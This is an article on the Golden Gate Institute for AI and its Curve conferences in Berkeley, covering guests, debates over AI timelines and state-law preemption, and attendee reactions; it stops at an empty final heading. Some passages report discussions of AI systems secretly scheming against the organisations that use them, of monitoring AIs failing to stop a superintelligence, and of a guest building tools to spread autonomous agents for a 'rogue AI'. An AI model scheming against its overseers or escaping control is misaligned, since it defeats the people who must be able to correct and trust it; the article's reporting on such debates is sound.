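# The Golden Gate Institute for AI and what people have written about its Curve conferences

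## The first conference in 2024 and the founding of the institute

The Curve is a yearly conference on how fast artificial intelligence will advance, how it will affect work and national security, whether it could cause a catastrophe, and what rules, if any, governments should write. The Golden Gate Institute for AI, a US nonprofit, runs it over a weekend at Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley, California. The guests include staff of the frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), safety researchers, officials, think-tank analysts, investors and journalists. Conferences took place in November 2024, October 2025 and October 2026.

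Rachel Weinberg founded the conference before the institute existed, and ran the first one on 22–24 November 2024. The organisers planned for 150 people, the great majority of them invited, according to *Transformative AI discourse in >280 characters*, The Curve's page for prospective sponsors. They wanted people who put safety first and people who wanted to slow AI down, as well as advocates of open-source models and of progress. *The Curve 2025* (2025), Second Thoughts' announcement of the second conference, puts attendance at about 220.

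Weinberg came to the job from Manifund, a nonprofit that passes charitable money to projects in AI safety, biosecurity and animal welfare. A few months before The Curve, Weinberg (2024) described in *Manifesting Manifest* running Manifest, a festival on forecasting and prediction markets with some 600 guests. She ran it with two partners, one of them her husband, Austin Chen, who heads Manifund. Chen thought Manifest should be open to everybody, partly because another conference had once turned down his application. The Curve, by contrast, picked its guests. In Manifund's funding appeal *Mox, a coworking & events space in SF*, Chen listed The Curve 2024 among the conferences Manifund had organised, and gave its theme as bridging the AI safety and San Francisco tech scenes. Manifund also co-hosted the 2025 conference, but by 2026 the institute was the only host.

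Weinberg, Steve Newman and Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman founded the institute in the spring of 2025. Newman is a programmer who co-founded Writely, the start-up that became Google Docs, and he had been writing Am I Stronger Yet?, a newsletter about AI. On the newsletter's "about" page, Newman lists himself as chairman and president, Stinebrickner-Kauffman as chief executive and Weinberg as director of events. Stinebrickner-Kauffman had previously run a venture fund for social causes and an AI consultancy for nonprofits.

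The Golden Gate Institute for AI holds The Curve and smaller meetings through the year, and publishes the newsletter, which Newman renamed Second Thoughts. The new name reflects the newsletter's policy of comparing reactions to the news after they have accumulated, rather than trying to report it first. The institute lists four subjects for its work on its website: the pace of AI progress, its economic effects, democracy and governance, and how to bring about AI's benefits. The list has no separate entry for catastrophic risk, which took up much of the first conference.

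Only some of the institute's finances are public. The Packard Foundation, a large Californian philanthropy, granted it $450,000 in 2026 as core support over 36 months, or about $150,000 a year. The foundation's grants database entry, Packard Foundation's *Social Good Fund Inc*, shows the money going through Social Good Fund, a charity that receives grants on behalf of smaller projects. The conference also brings in money from sponsors. In 2024 the standard sponsorship package cost $10,000. A later price list from the Golden Gate Institute for AI, apparently for the 2025 conference, ran from $8,000 to $80,000, and each of the eight packages priced at $20,000 or more included a session on the programme. If all eight had sold, sponsors would have paid $280,000 and filled eight slots. This is a common way to fund a conference, but it means that some sessions were on the programme because sponsors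 paid for them.

### Newman's argument

Newman made the case for the institute in Second Thoughts' *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI*, starting with two forecasts. AI 2027, published in April 2025 by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, is a scenario in which superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks) arrives within a few years. At about the same time, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released an interview with two researchers from Epoch AI, which studies AI trends, under a title that put human-level AI 30 years away. Newman considered the Epoch researchers and the AI 2027 team equally qualified. Despite having worked in technology for 40 years and spending much of every day following AI, he could not work out how the two forecasts related to each other.

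Newman argues that questions about AI draw on many fields and change quickly, so experts have no time to reach a consensus and laypeople cannot keep up. Legislators, company heads and civic groups have to make decisions anyway, and there are serious risks in both directions. Needless restrictions could deprive people of better medicine and schooling, while neglect could enable bioterrorism or mass surveillance. When the experts talk past one another, the people who must decide cannot tell whom to believe. They end up in needless fights or do nothing, and his example of inaction is the failure to adopt even basic transparency measures. He attributes the problem to bubbles. People in AI mostly meet others who share their field, incentives and opinions, and too little information passes between bubbles.

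His remedy is to bring the right people together in a room. He concedes that this sounds too obvious to be a plan, and suggests that may be why nobody was doing it. The organisers choose a topic, pick the group, prepare the discussion and, where they can, publish what comes of it. One such meeting had already led to a post on the kinds of human activity that AI still did badly. The meetings are supposed to provide material for the newsletter, because the people doing the work are best placed to explain what is going on in AI.

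The diagnosis is persuasive, but it is less clear that a conference is the cure. If two forecasters disagree because they have never properly talked, a weekend in Berkeley could help a lot. If they have read the same evidence and weighed it differently, talking can show them where they disagree, but they will have to wait for events to learn who was right. Newman promises that the newsletter will find the fundamental questions underneath a disagreement. That goal is more modest than helping the world through a transition, and a conference could plausibly achieve it. His transparency example is awkward because some disputes about AI are over what people want, and better information does not settle those. Someone who opposes transparency rules would not attribute their absence to confusion.

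As proof that the remedy works, Newman offered the 2024 conference, which he called a "smash success", and several smaller events since.

### The format and the entry criterion

The organisers built the weekend around conversation. In their 2025 announcement in Second Thoughts, they encouraged guests to skip sessions to talk to each other, and offered a roster to help them find the people they wanted to meet. Workshops, debates and on-stage interviews outnumber lectures, and after most talks the speaker holds an office hour where unconvinced attendees can discuss their objections at length. The venue suits conversation and stays open late into the night. Eli Pariser, author of *The Filter Bubble*, who attended in 2025, described it in Second Thoughts' *What I Saw Around The Curve* as a cluster of converted houses, with many sessions in rooms the size of a living room.

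One track runs under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. A lab employee or an official can then go further than their employer's public position, but people outside the room cannot hold them to what they said.

Misha Glouberman, who has designed events for more than 20 years, called the first conference a "remarkable exception" among thoughtlessly run ones. His *Everything you did to make your conference better actually made it worse* argues that conferences are for bringing people together, and that the world has had better tools for delivering information since the printing press. He thinks many conferences do worse than an organiser who just sends all the guests to a park or a bar, because they fill the day with things that stop people from meeting. The first conference's roster, late closing time and permission to skip the talks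 are close to what he prescribes. Glouberman is not quite an outside judge, since *The Blog* lists a conversation about AI risk that he joined at Weinberg's earlier festival, Manifest. His praise is also for the design, which doesn't show whether anybody left Berkeley better informed.

Guests could attend the 2025 conference by invitation or application. The organisers said that all of them would expect AI to be a transformative technology, work to shape its course, be exceptional at what they do, and argue constructively. The 2026 site, Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve*, has nearly the same list. It also says that entry is by invitation only, although it gives deadlines for applications, and that journalists go through the same process as everyone else. The wording for 2024 was looser, but the sponsor page already described the guests as people working on the trajectory of "transformative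 AI".

That first condition determines which arguments the conference can have. "Transformative" can mean good or bad, so the condition admits accelerationists, who want faster AI development and oppose most rules on it. It also admits people who expect enormous change but find the talk of catastrophe overblown, and people who take the danger seriously but think regulation would make it worse. It tends to exclude capability sceptics, who doubt that current AI methods will lead to transformative systems at all. This is a loss by Newman's own standards, because his founding example was a disagreement over how soon powerful AI will come, and the sceptics are at one extreme of that disagreement.

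In practice, some of them got in. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Past editions* lists 50 names from the first two conferences, but not the year each person attended. They include Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor and perhaps the best-known critic of large language models (the systems behind chatbots), and Sayash Kapoor, co-author of AI as Normal Technology, which holds that AI will spread slowly through society, as earlier technologies did. Both men meet the condition if it is read generously. A technology can spread slowly and still transform nearly everything, as electricity did, and Marcus expects powerful AI to arrive one day through a method other than large language models. But a few such guests among several hundred are too few to form an opposing side, and nearly everyone in a wall poll at the 2025 conference ranked AI above electricity and the internet, as Mowshowitz (2025)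 reported in *Bending the Curve*.

### What attendees said about 2024

Casey Newton, a technology journalist, attended the first conference and wrote about it within two weeks in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He found it highly useful and learned a lot about the state of AI development and efforts to align it with human interests. But he thought it fell short if the point was to have accelerationists argue with people who want to slow AI development down. He encountered a great deal of existential dread, and did not think he had heard anyone say that it should speed up.

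Most of the column is about the gap Newton noticed that weekend between critics of AI who work on it and critics who do not. The outsiders, as he caricatured them, believe that AI "is fake and sucks". In their view, language models predict text without understanding it, larger models bring diminishing gains, and the industry will never earn back what it has spent. The insiders believe that AI is real and dangerous. Newton sided with the insiders, citing ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users at the time and newer models' repeated success on questions that Marcus had used to embarrass older ones. Marcus replied that companies train new models on the published examples, so the models still fail on slight variations.

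Newton may well have been right about the technology, but The Curve was a poor place to learn what critics in general think. The organisers had gathered people who were working on transformative AI, and a researcher who thought the whole thing overrated had little reason to attend. The absence of accelerationists is harder to explain, because the selection rule did not exclude them and the organisers had said they wanted advocates of progress.

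Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly digest of AI news, noticed the same absence. He belongs to the safety camp, whose main concern is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and whose members mostly favour regulation. Mowshowitz (2024), in *AI #92: Behind the Curve*, published days after the event, called it a great conference that felt more like "a normal Lighthaven conference" than like what the organisers had pitched. The dramatic arguments with accelerationists never happened, and he took some of the blame for not seeking them out. He talked with Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, and with Eli Dourado about economic growth. He also met a guest named Anton, whose posts online had led him to expect a maddening opponent but who was perfectly reasonable in person. Mowshowitz partly regretted the politeness, because he had hoped to hear the other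 side's best arguments and to learn what might persuade it.

The sessions he describes also lean towards the safety camp's concerns. They include a question-and-answer session on the prospect that everyone dies, and a screening of a documentary on SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed two months earlier. Neither man could have attended every session, and guests did argue over rules in at least one, a debate on liability for AI models in which Ball took part. Still, a reporter and a committed member of the safety camp formed the same impression, and the organisers had not picked either of them to vouch for the event.

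Mowshowitz also gives the best account of how the conversations affected people's opinions, though his own changed little. He tried to convince several guests that an AI could become far more persuasive than any human being, and failed, which he noted was ironic. A tabletop exercise run by Kokotajlo had more effect on him. Its players act as labs, governments and the AIs themselves during a period of very rapid progress. Mowshowitz played OpenAI, deciding as he imagined its chief executive, Sam Altman, would. All the players eventually handed their decisions over to the AIs, since anyone who refused would lose to someone who did not. The story ended well only because a dice roll at the start had given the AIs good aims. Mowshowitz wrote that the pull towards simply trusting the AIs was stronger than he had realised, which deepened a worry he already had.

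The warmer accounts mostly reach the public through the organisers. In the founding essay in Second Thoughts Newman quoted four attendees:

- Dave Kasten, an AI policy consultant, had some of the best conversations on AI policy of his life. He felt he now understood in much more detail how Jack Clark of Anthropic, Kokotajlo and Ball each see things from the inside.
- Eric Gastfriend, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, liked the mix of "tribes" and found the major players surprisingly easy to talk to.
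- Ball had a great time and praised the quality of the conversation and debate.
- Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*, who hosts a podcast with Newton, said it felt like "an event where history was happening".

A launch announcement is unlikely to quote disappointed attendees, so these four comments deserve somewhat less weight. Newman also introduced Ball as a member of the institute's advisory board when *The Future and Its Friends* (Ball, 2025) appeared in Second Thoughts after the second conference. Ball praised the 2024 conference before the institute existed, so that praise was probably just his opinion, but the same cannot be said of his praise since then.

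None of the four contradicts Newton, since a guest can have excellent conversations across several tribes in a room where one tribe is barely present. Kasten's remark is the most informative because it names three people with different positions: one helps run a frontier lab, one left a lab and warns of superintelligence within years, and one is wary of AI regulation. Understanding such people better is the sort of gain to expect if Newman is right, though it falls short of agreement, which he had not promised. Roose's sentence describes the atmosphere, and the organisers have used it most, at the top of the 2025 announcement and again on the 2026 site.

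A record of what people believed before and after the conference would be better evidence. Newman mentions one such record, a list by another attendee, Nathan Young, of things he had changed his mind about after talking to people from tribes he does not normally mix with. This is the most concrete kind of evidence that the 2024 conference had an effect, since the other testimonials are about enjoyment. Newman linked to the list without repeating any item on it, so his essay does not show whether Young changed his mind about a large question, such as how soon superintelligence might come, or about small ones.

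The organisers do not seem to have published an attendee survey, a full review or accounts for any of the three conferences. The nearest thing is *Reflections on The Curve*, for which Second Thoughts asked a few of the 350 people at the 2025 conference to write something, then put the best parts in bold. Weinberg has experience with attendee feedback from another event. After Manifest in 2024, she wrote about reading its guests' feedback and how the negative comments, though a small minority, stayed with her for days.

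## The 2025 conference and what opposing camps learned from each other

The second Curve took place on 3–5 October 2025. The organisers had planned for 250 guests, according to their announcement in Second Thoughts, but about 350 came. Lab staff, safety researchers and policy analysts were there again, along with more people from outside the industry. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, gave a talk. Alexandra Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, came to warn about privacy. Joe Allen came from War Room, the podcast of Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The public guest list also included the science fiction writer Ted Chiang and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

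Mowshowitz thought the argument had changed as well. In 2024 the guests had debated trade-offs, but in 2025 he found the accelerationists and the people worried about AI mostly getting along. He attributed this to politics outside the conference, where the measures that had any chance of passing seemed to him either better or worse for nearly everyone there. The guests still disagreed about how fast AI would change the world and whether it could take over.

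### Kapoor and Kokotajlo

Sayash Kapoor and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, held a session on what they agreed about. It lasted three hours, according to Anton Leicht's *A Coalition For The Future*, an essay for the institute's newsletter. Eli Pariser wrote in Second Thoughts that both men thought the coding tasks an AI can carry out on its own might grow fourfold within a year. Both also expected revenue to keep growing exponentially, perhaps to $60–70 billion in 2026. Pariser does not say whose revenue, but the most likely reading seems to be the leading labs' combined sales. The two disagreed about recursive self-improvement, where AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Kapoor's side thinks that is a long way off, if it ever happens.

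The next month, the two teams published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk, listing 11 points of agreement. They wrote that AI might beat human experts on all the standard tests of capability by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. On policy, they agreed that developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should check developers' systems, and that nobody should give today's AI control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

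Both teams regard AI as a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", a system that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, only faster and cheaper. Both also accept that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, the results would not be normal. They therefore disagree mainly about whether anyone is close to building it. The three AI 2027 authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, somewhat later than their estimates when they published the scenario. Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline had roughly followed Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing.

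The joint essay came only partly from The Curve. The discussion began in July 2025 at a workshop run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, where participants spent two days looking for strong near-term disagreements and found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher who was there, wrote the first draft of the essay from conversations at the workshop, The Curve and elsewhere. The session at The Curve did teach people who had not followed the earlier discussion. Pariser came away thinking that critics often misread the normal-technology view as a forecast of slow progress, when its authors expect much faster change than most of the public does. Later that autumn Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, asked for more exchanges of this kind. Leicht saw the request as a point in the conference's favour, though it may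 also mean that word of the session had not reached Washington.

The two numerical forecasts are hard to check because Pariser doesn't name the companies or the measure of task size. They were right about the direction, at least at first. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher who attended the conference, wrote in early 2026 in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* that capabilities and revenue were both still growing exponentially.

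The disagreement over self-improvement is about what holds AI research back. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and come out far more capable. Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan answer that the main obstacles are outside the lab, because a system has to learn from real-world use, which takes time however clever its design. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that self-improvement would make this more likely.

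Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who campaigns for open models (which anyone can download and run), spent much of the weekend on this question. He wrote in Interconnects' *Thoughts on The Curve* that AI 2027 had become the standard frame for these debates. People assumed that AI would first automate the work of the engineers who run experiments and then that of the scientists who think them up, and they argued only about the dates. Lambert expects the first step within three to seven years but doubts the second will come within five to ten. He argues that an AI that replaces a researcher has to outperform a researcher using the same AI, and that AI systems become harder to improve as they grow more complicated.

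Over dinner, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, tried to summarize Lambert's position. He said the difficulty of scaling up computing power would cancel out the gains from better tools, so progress would feel steady rather than exponential. Lambert thought this was close but left out his point about complexity. Of the exchanges guests described, this one comes closest to what Newman had promised, because two people who disagreed worked out where they disagreed. Neither seems to have changed his mind much. After reading Lambert's account, Mowshowitz objected that Lambert had forgotten how much everything speeds up once AI does part of the research.

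The gap was still wide the following spring. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who gave the closing talk at the 2025 conference, estimated at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement.

### Whether intelligence is enough to take over

Timothy Lee, a journalist, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, debated how hard it will be to keep AI agents under control. According to Pariser, Lee argued that intelligence alone would not let a superintelligence take over the world, because the world is chaotic and even a brilliant plan would run into events nobody could have predicted. Lee also argued that other AI systems, perhaps a little less intelligent, would be watching and would try to stop it.

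Lee's first point is a good reason to doubt any story in which an AI foresees everything, though an AI that can adjust its plans as it goes may not need to. His second depends on whose side the other AIs are on. In their joint essay for Asterisk, Kapoor, Kokotajlo and their co-authors agreed that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, meaning it may have aims its makers did not intend. That would include any AIs used to guard against other AIs. The two teams divide much as Lee and Shlegeris did. Kapoor and Narayanan think outside controls will help manage AI's effects, while the AI 2027 team expects such controls to fail as AIs become increasingly superhuman.

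Pariser thought Lee was patient and compelling. Mowshowitz missed the debate because he was at another talk, but he had expected it to be extremely funny and one-sided, and he clearly did not expect Lee to win. Neither opinion is strong evidence of how the debate went, because Pariser says he has more sympathy for people who think the world is too messy to predict, and Mowshowitz had made up his mind before anyone spoke. Mowshowitz later heard Shlegeris speak about how to guard against AIs that secretly work against the organisation using them, and he left more pessimistic than Shlegeris. He wrote that you lose if you use AIs for important work when they are smarter than you and scheming against you.

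Lee heard many opposing views that weekend. He played in Kokotajlo's tabletop exercise and listened to Nate Soares, who believes superintelligent AI will kill everyone. He also sat on a panel with Gary Marcus, and noticed that people who think AI is practically useless were less well represented. A few weeks later, he placed himself between the extremes in his newsletter, Understanding AI. He wrote that today's AI is impressive and will improve, but companies will need years or decades to reorganise around it, much as factories took from the 1880s to the 1920s to widely adopt electric motors. He also thinks it will be many years, if ever, before companies stop hiring people to oversee the building of new models. He had made a similar point in 2024, so the conference does not seem to have changed his mind.

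### Joe Allen and the safety camp

Pariser writes that the most crowded session of the weekend was Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman's interview with Joe Allen. Allen was the transhumanism editor at War Room, although he strongly opposes transhumanism, the movement to enhance people with technology. He also opposes surveillance and most AI, from what Pariser calls a somewhat apocalyptic Christian point of view. Pariser thought Allen was well received partly because so few other speakers used moral or spiritual language.

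In the organisers' round-up of guests' reflections on the weekend, published in Second Thoughts, Clark brought up the horseshoe theory, which holds that the two ends of the political spectrum are closer to each other than to the centre. He wrote that Bay Area safety researchers and the hard right both fear AI could damage society so badly that everyone should be very careful about deploying it, and that they might therefore form a coalition.

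The opposing camps did share a worry, but it was already evident before the conference. The NonZero Newsletter reported that two prominent Republicans, Senator Marsha Blackburn and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, had led the fight that summer against a provision to stop states from regulating AI. A coalition would also struggle to agree on its goals. Some people in the safety camp want to make AI safe so that it can cure diseases and lengthen lives, and Allen objects to parts of that future even if nothing goes wrong. Lab staff at the same conference predicted a fight between people who want to merge with technology and people who want human life to stay mortal.

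In his contribution to the round-up, Allen called The Curve "an incubator for ideological mutants" and admitted that he had enjoyed himself. By September 2026 he had left War Room and was debating the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale in front of conservatives in Dallas. In Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate*, he describes the data centre as an incubator for "algorithmic immigrants" that have already broken out and invaded other companies. The safety camp has long feared that AI systems would escape control, and Allen puts that fear in the vocabulary of the populist right. He could have picked up the idea in Berkeley or from the news.

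### The wall poll

The organisers' team put up boards where guests could answer questions with pins. One question was how important AI would be, on a scale modelled on the Richter scale. The scale put cars, electricity and the internet in the 8s; fire, the wheel, agriculture and the printing press in the 9s; and the rise of the human species at 10. Mowshowitz saw dozens of pins, most around 10 and a few above it. He wrote that only one person had gone as low as a high 8.

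The person who set up the board replied to his review that this pin was a sample, not a guest's answer. They had placed three, at 8, 9 and 10, to show people how the board worked, and had wrongly guessed that some guests would go lower.

So no guest who voted thought that AI would merely match the internet. The vote is weak evidence of informed opinion in general, because guests had to expect AI to be transformative to get in. It may not even reflect the views of everyone present. Kapoor was there, and his comparisons of AI with electricity and the internet seem to put it at about 8. Either he did not vote, or he would place AI higher than his reputation suggests, which would fit what Pariser noticed about him. On another board, about whether misuse or misalignment was the greater worry, nearly everyone answered "both".

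### Praise and complaints

The organisers' round-up in Second Thoughts is almost entirely positive. Sam Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called The Curve the best AI conference there is and said it helps people from Washington see what San Francisco technologists see. Helen Toner, who then led CSET, recalled a firepit conversation with a famous researcher who had grown more hopeful about his unusual approach to building safe superintelligence. Sabrina Ross, a policy director at Meta, came to think that people who fear AI and people who welcome it often start from the same facts. She wrote that both groups want transparency, the first to catch danger early and the second to build trust.

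The round-up also thanks "constructive critics like Boaz", presumably Barak, but everyone the institute chose to quote at length was pleased. Their accounts of what they learned are more useful than their reports of enjoying it. Ross may well be right that both groups like transparency, though people who agree on that can still disagree about whether the law should require it. Givens found that leaders on the left and the right shared her worry about how much an AI assistant will know about its user, and she ended by asking whether shared concerns could lead to shared plans. Weingarten heard dozens of ideas for protecting students and hoped to put them into training for union members, where an outsider could check whether they appear.

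Mowshowitz heard Weingarten's talk and was unconvinced. She said teachers do not worry much about pupils cheating with chatbots, and that education is all about human interaction. He agreed with her about keeping phones out of schools, but did not see why interaction should matter more than learning, and thought parts of the talk sounded like a call to protect jobs.

He enjoyed the conference overall, but his larger complaint was that speakers in many sessions silently assumed AI would stop improving near its level at the time. They discussed how to strengthen democracy with AI tools, or what to do about jobs and privacy, as if little else would change. Lambert complained of nearly the opposite in Interconnects. He wrote that everyone seemed totally convinced human-level AI was coming soon, and that no one talked about how the models work or how companies train them. He had also expected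 to hear more about China's rise in open models.

They were probably both right. Lambert had spent the weekend in debates about when powerful AI will arrive, while Mowshowitz tried to avoid them. When someone in a small group proposed the subject, Mowshowitz said no, was overruled, and after a while walked away. The guests had sorted themselves into something like separate conferences, which is easy at an event that encourages people to skip sessions and find the conversations they want.

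Pariser found many of the lab staff's ideas interesting, but complained that they lacked any general sense of politics, history or how societies behave. Some staff predicted that something like gaming would replace work, or that people would license digital copies of themselves. Pariser called a talk by Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, especially vivid. Mowshowitz liked much of it too, but found it too tame. Achiam had said openly that he was mostly assuming AI would do what people want. Mowshowitz minded the unstated assumptions more, above all that AI's abilities would stop growing before they caused bigger trouble. Achiam posted the recording in *The Challenge of the Intelligence Age*, and says that many other sessions are on YouTube.

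Mowshowitz wrote that some strong disagreements were present at the conference but did not get discussed. For example, a guest who goes by Deepfates told people about working for a rogue AI and building technology to spread autonomous agents, and they responded with polite confusion. Mowshowitz took Deepfates to be content for AIs to end up in charge. One reader of his review thought somebody should have asked why.

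In the closing session, Clark compared the world to a child who fears that the dark shapes in the bedroom are monsters, turns on the light and finds that they are. The first questioner asked why he was building them if he was so afraid. Clark answered that a company at the frontier can see the dangers and make them public, so that governments act. He admitted that such disclosures could expose Anthropic to lawsuits, and lightly suggested some form of legal protection. Pariser believed Clark was sincere but thought the plan was one of the wildest ideas he had ever heard, rather like founding Shell to compete with Exxon while being open about the harm that oil does.

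A helper who looked after one of the rooms in return for a place at the conference gave a more modest account of what people learned. The careful choice of guests let people drop their guard with those from opposing camps, and the helper guessed that this mattered more than anything else at the event. The helper had expected policy people to be out of touch, because their proposals lag so far behind the technology, but found them much better informed. Pariser changed his mind about where the labs should direct their effort. He came to feel that making each AI model behave well matters less than building the equivalent of teachers, police forces and markets for a world with billions of models. He admitted that he was applying a frame he already liked to a new field.

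## The 2025 bargain over state AI laws and what became of it

Much of the private talk at the 2025 conference was about a possible deal. The safety camp would get federal safety rules for frontier models, and accelerationists would get federal preemption, meaning a US law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, described this "grand bargain" in his essay for Second Thoughts. He talked to few people at The Curve who would have turned it down if the choice had been theirs. Leicht wanted the deal himself, so his account is not neutral, and the institute noted above his essay that it does not endorse particular policies.

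The idea was probably circulating before the conference. Dean Ball had proposed a version in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, about a week before Leicht published his full argument, *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, which appeared within days of the conference. That summer, accelerationists had tried and failed to get a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws through Congress without offering anything in return. An ordinary bill would need the votes of about seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster, according to *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, a commentary from the legal think tank LawAI. Anyone who still wanted preemption therefore had to offer concessions.

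### Leicht's case for settling early

Leicht expected AI politics to get worse for both camps. As people encounter AI in their own lives, they worry about their jobs and their children, and politicians respond. Very little of this attention goes to the risks of frontier models. He thought the safety camp would become a minor partner in a coalition led by unions and child safety groups, while accelerationists would lose ground to right-wing populists who distrust technology companies. He argued that the two camps have more in common with each other than with these allies, since both believe AI will be transformative and want its benefits, and that they should write down a settlement both can accept while they still have the influence to get one.

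Many safety advocates thought their position would improve with time, because regulation is popular and accelerationists were losing ground. Leicht agreed that they were gaining on the accelerationists, but thought this was little evidence of what they could pass. Unions and child safety groups had helped defeat the moratorium because it threatened state laws they each valued. They have no similar reason to fight for rules on catastrophic risk when they could have a simpler bill about jobs or children. Safety advocates could try to add clauses to those bills, but Leicht expected sponsors to drop these clauses first to win over a company or a hesitant colleague.

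His terms were narrow but strong federal rules in exchange for preemption that also covered some state laws unrelated to catastrophic risk. Ball had offered the safety camp roughly a federal copy of SB 53, a California law signed days before the conference that requires frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Leicht thought this was too little and suggested adding at least light-touch testing before release or some basic rules for the companies themselves. A reader commenting on Ball's post in Hyperdimensional made the same objection. The reader wrote that the labs are not about to leave California, so a federal SB 53 is not worth much, and that accelerationists would in return get protection from a wave of state laws and forgiveness for years of bad-faith attacks.

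Leicht also wanted the early negotiations to be private. Safety groups could later voice mild reservations in public while letting congressional offices know that they would not fight the deal. Many laws probably pass this way. But the unions and child safety groups would have had good reason to feel cheated, because the two camps would be trading away state laws that matter mostly to other people. Leicht knew the deal would damage the safety camp's relations with its allies, but he argued that staying loyal to them would not get the camp's laws passed either.

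### Distrust and money

The camps had already fought over SB 1047, the vetoed California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Many of the guests had been on opposite sides. In his essay for the institute, Leicht wrote that this history left each side wondering whether the other really wanted a deal or was setting a trap, and whether it might do better by tricking the other side first. He also thought that people who are losing influence overall can find comfort in a small fight they might win.

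Both sides also had money to spend on politics. Leading the Future is a super-PAC, a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed it with an initial $100 million. Leicht imagined its staff phoning congressional offices, mentioning the $100 million, and naming safety organisations they had better not talk to. Since few voters care about frontier safety, most offices would have no reason to resist. Safety donors could spend their own money, but they could not promise to protect every member of Congress.

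Others were less afraid of the super-PACs. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety argued that lobbying brings sharply diminishing returns, as Transformer reported in *We're all behind The Curve* the week after the conference.

### The room and the public

The main essay in that issue of Transformer is by its editor, Shakeel Hashim, who had moderated Jack Clark's closing talk. He wrote that leaving the conference felt like coming back from the Moon. People outside were asking whether the market could survive an AI crash, while the guests were asking whether democracy could survive an AI boom, and discussing a coming culture war over AI personhood and who should govern space. Hashim thought the guests might well be right about what was coming. He also told those most worried about catastrophe to take a crash seriously, because an economic crisis would make it harder to do anything about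 the other risks. Many guests also worried about how much the AI companies were spending on politics.

Afra Wang went to the conference and wrote *The Room Where AI Happens* for her newsletter, Concurrent. Second Thoughts' round-up quoted the passage in which she addressed the piece to people without technical backgrounds or insider status. Leicht retells the moment behind the title. Wang looked across a table, saw Ben Buchanan, who had been President Biden's special adviser on AI, and concluded that this was the room where it happens.

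The guests at The Curve included former officials and people with influence over current ones, but the decision on preemption lay with Congress, whose members answer to the public that Hashim described. Hashim worried that this public was paying attention to other things and could not hear the people at The Curve. Leicht worried that once the public did pay attention, it would push those people aside.

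### From October 2025 to the spring

Leicht finished his essay for the institute a few weeks after the conference, when the signs were mixed. A public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence had confirmed many people's worst suspicions about the safety movement, and angry posts about Anthropic and SB 53 had made just as many doubt that accelerationists would compromise. But Sriram Krishnan's post asking for more exchanges like Kapoor and Kokotajlo's thoughtfully explained his disagreements with the safety camp and how to narrow them, and many safety advocates had replied in the same spirit. Leicht hoped that by the next conference people would look back on a year of "détente and rapprochement". If they did, he wrote, The Curve would have played a vital part.

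Within weeks the two sides were fighting over preemption in public. In *The Night Before Preemption*, written that autumn, Leicht counted at least three attempts to pass it in Congress, including one to attach it to the annual defence bill. Leading the Future was spending $10 million on a three-week campaign for preemption. Someone had leaked a draft executive order against state AI laws, which Leicht read as a way to frighten Congress into acting. The opposing coalition ranged from Steve Bannon to Joseph Gordon-Levitt. It looked much more like the alliance between the safety camp and the hard right that Clark had imagined in Berkeley than the one Leicht wanted.

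The attempt to use the defence bill failed. President Trump signed the order in December, but its legal force was doubtful and even its supporters called it a stopgap until Congress acted. In a discussion that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) published that month, Leicht said the order might push Congress to legislate or might harden the opponents, who could wait for the midterm elections. SB 53 stayed in force, and New York's governor signed a weakened version of a similar bill, the RAISE Act. Early in the new year, Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (2026) predicted deadlock until the midterms, because Democrats could expect better terms and more credit in the next Congress.

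The spending went as he had feared. Safety donors set up their own super-PAC, with Anthropic's involvement, and in late 2025 he put the two sides' combined pledges at $150 million. That figure does not show what either side had spent by November 2026. Leading the Future first targeted Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress in New York. Many people in the industry could accept Bores's policies, and the attacks brought him national coverage and donations.

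By April 2026 Leicht sounded tired of making the argument. In *Failing the Future*, written before Bores's primary, he predicted that Bores might well lose but that people would keep arguing about whether the money had mattered. He saw that dispute as already a failure for Leading the Future, whose strategy depended on clear defeats that would scare other politicians. He mostly blamed accelerationists, who had asked for preemption with nothing in exchange and then talked about a national framework without seeming to want one. Their choices, he wrote, were making it increasingly hard to argue for an alliance in the centre.

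### The nearest thing to the bargain

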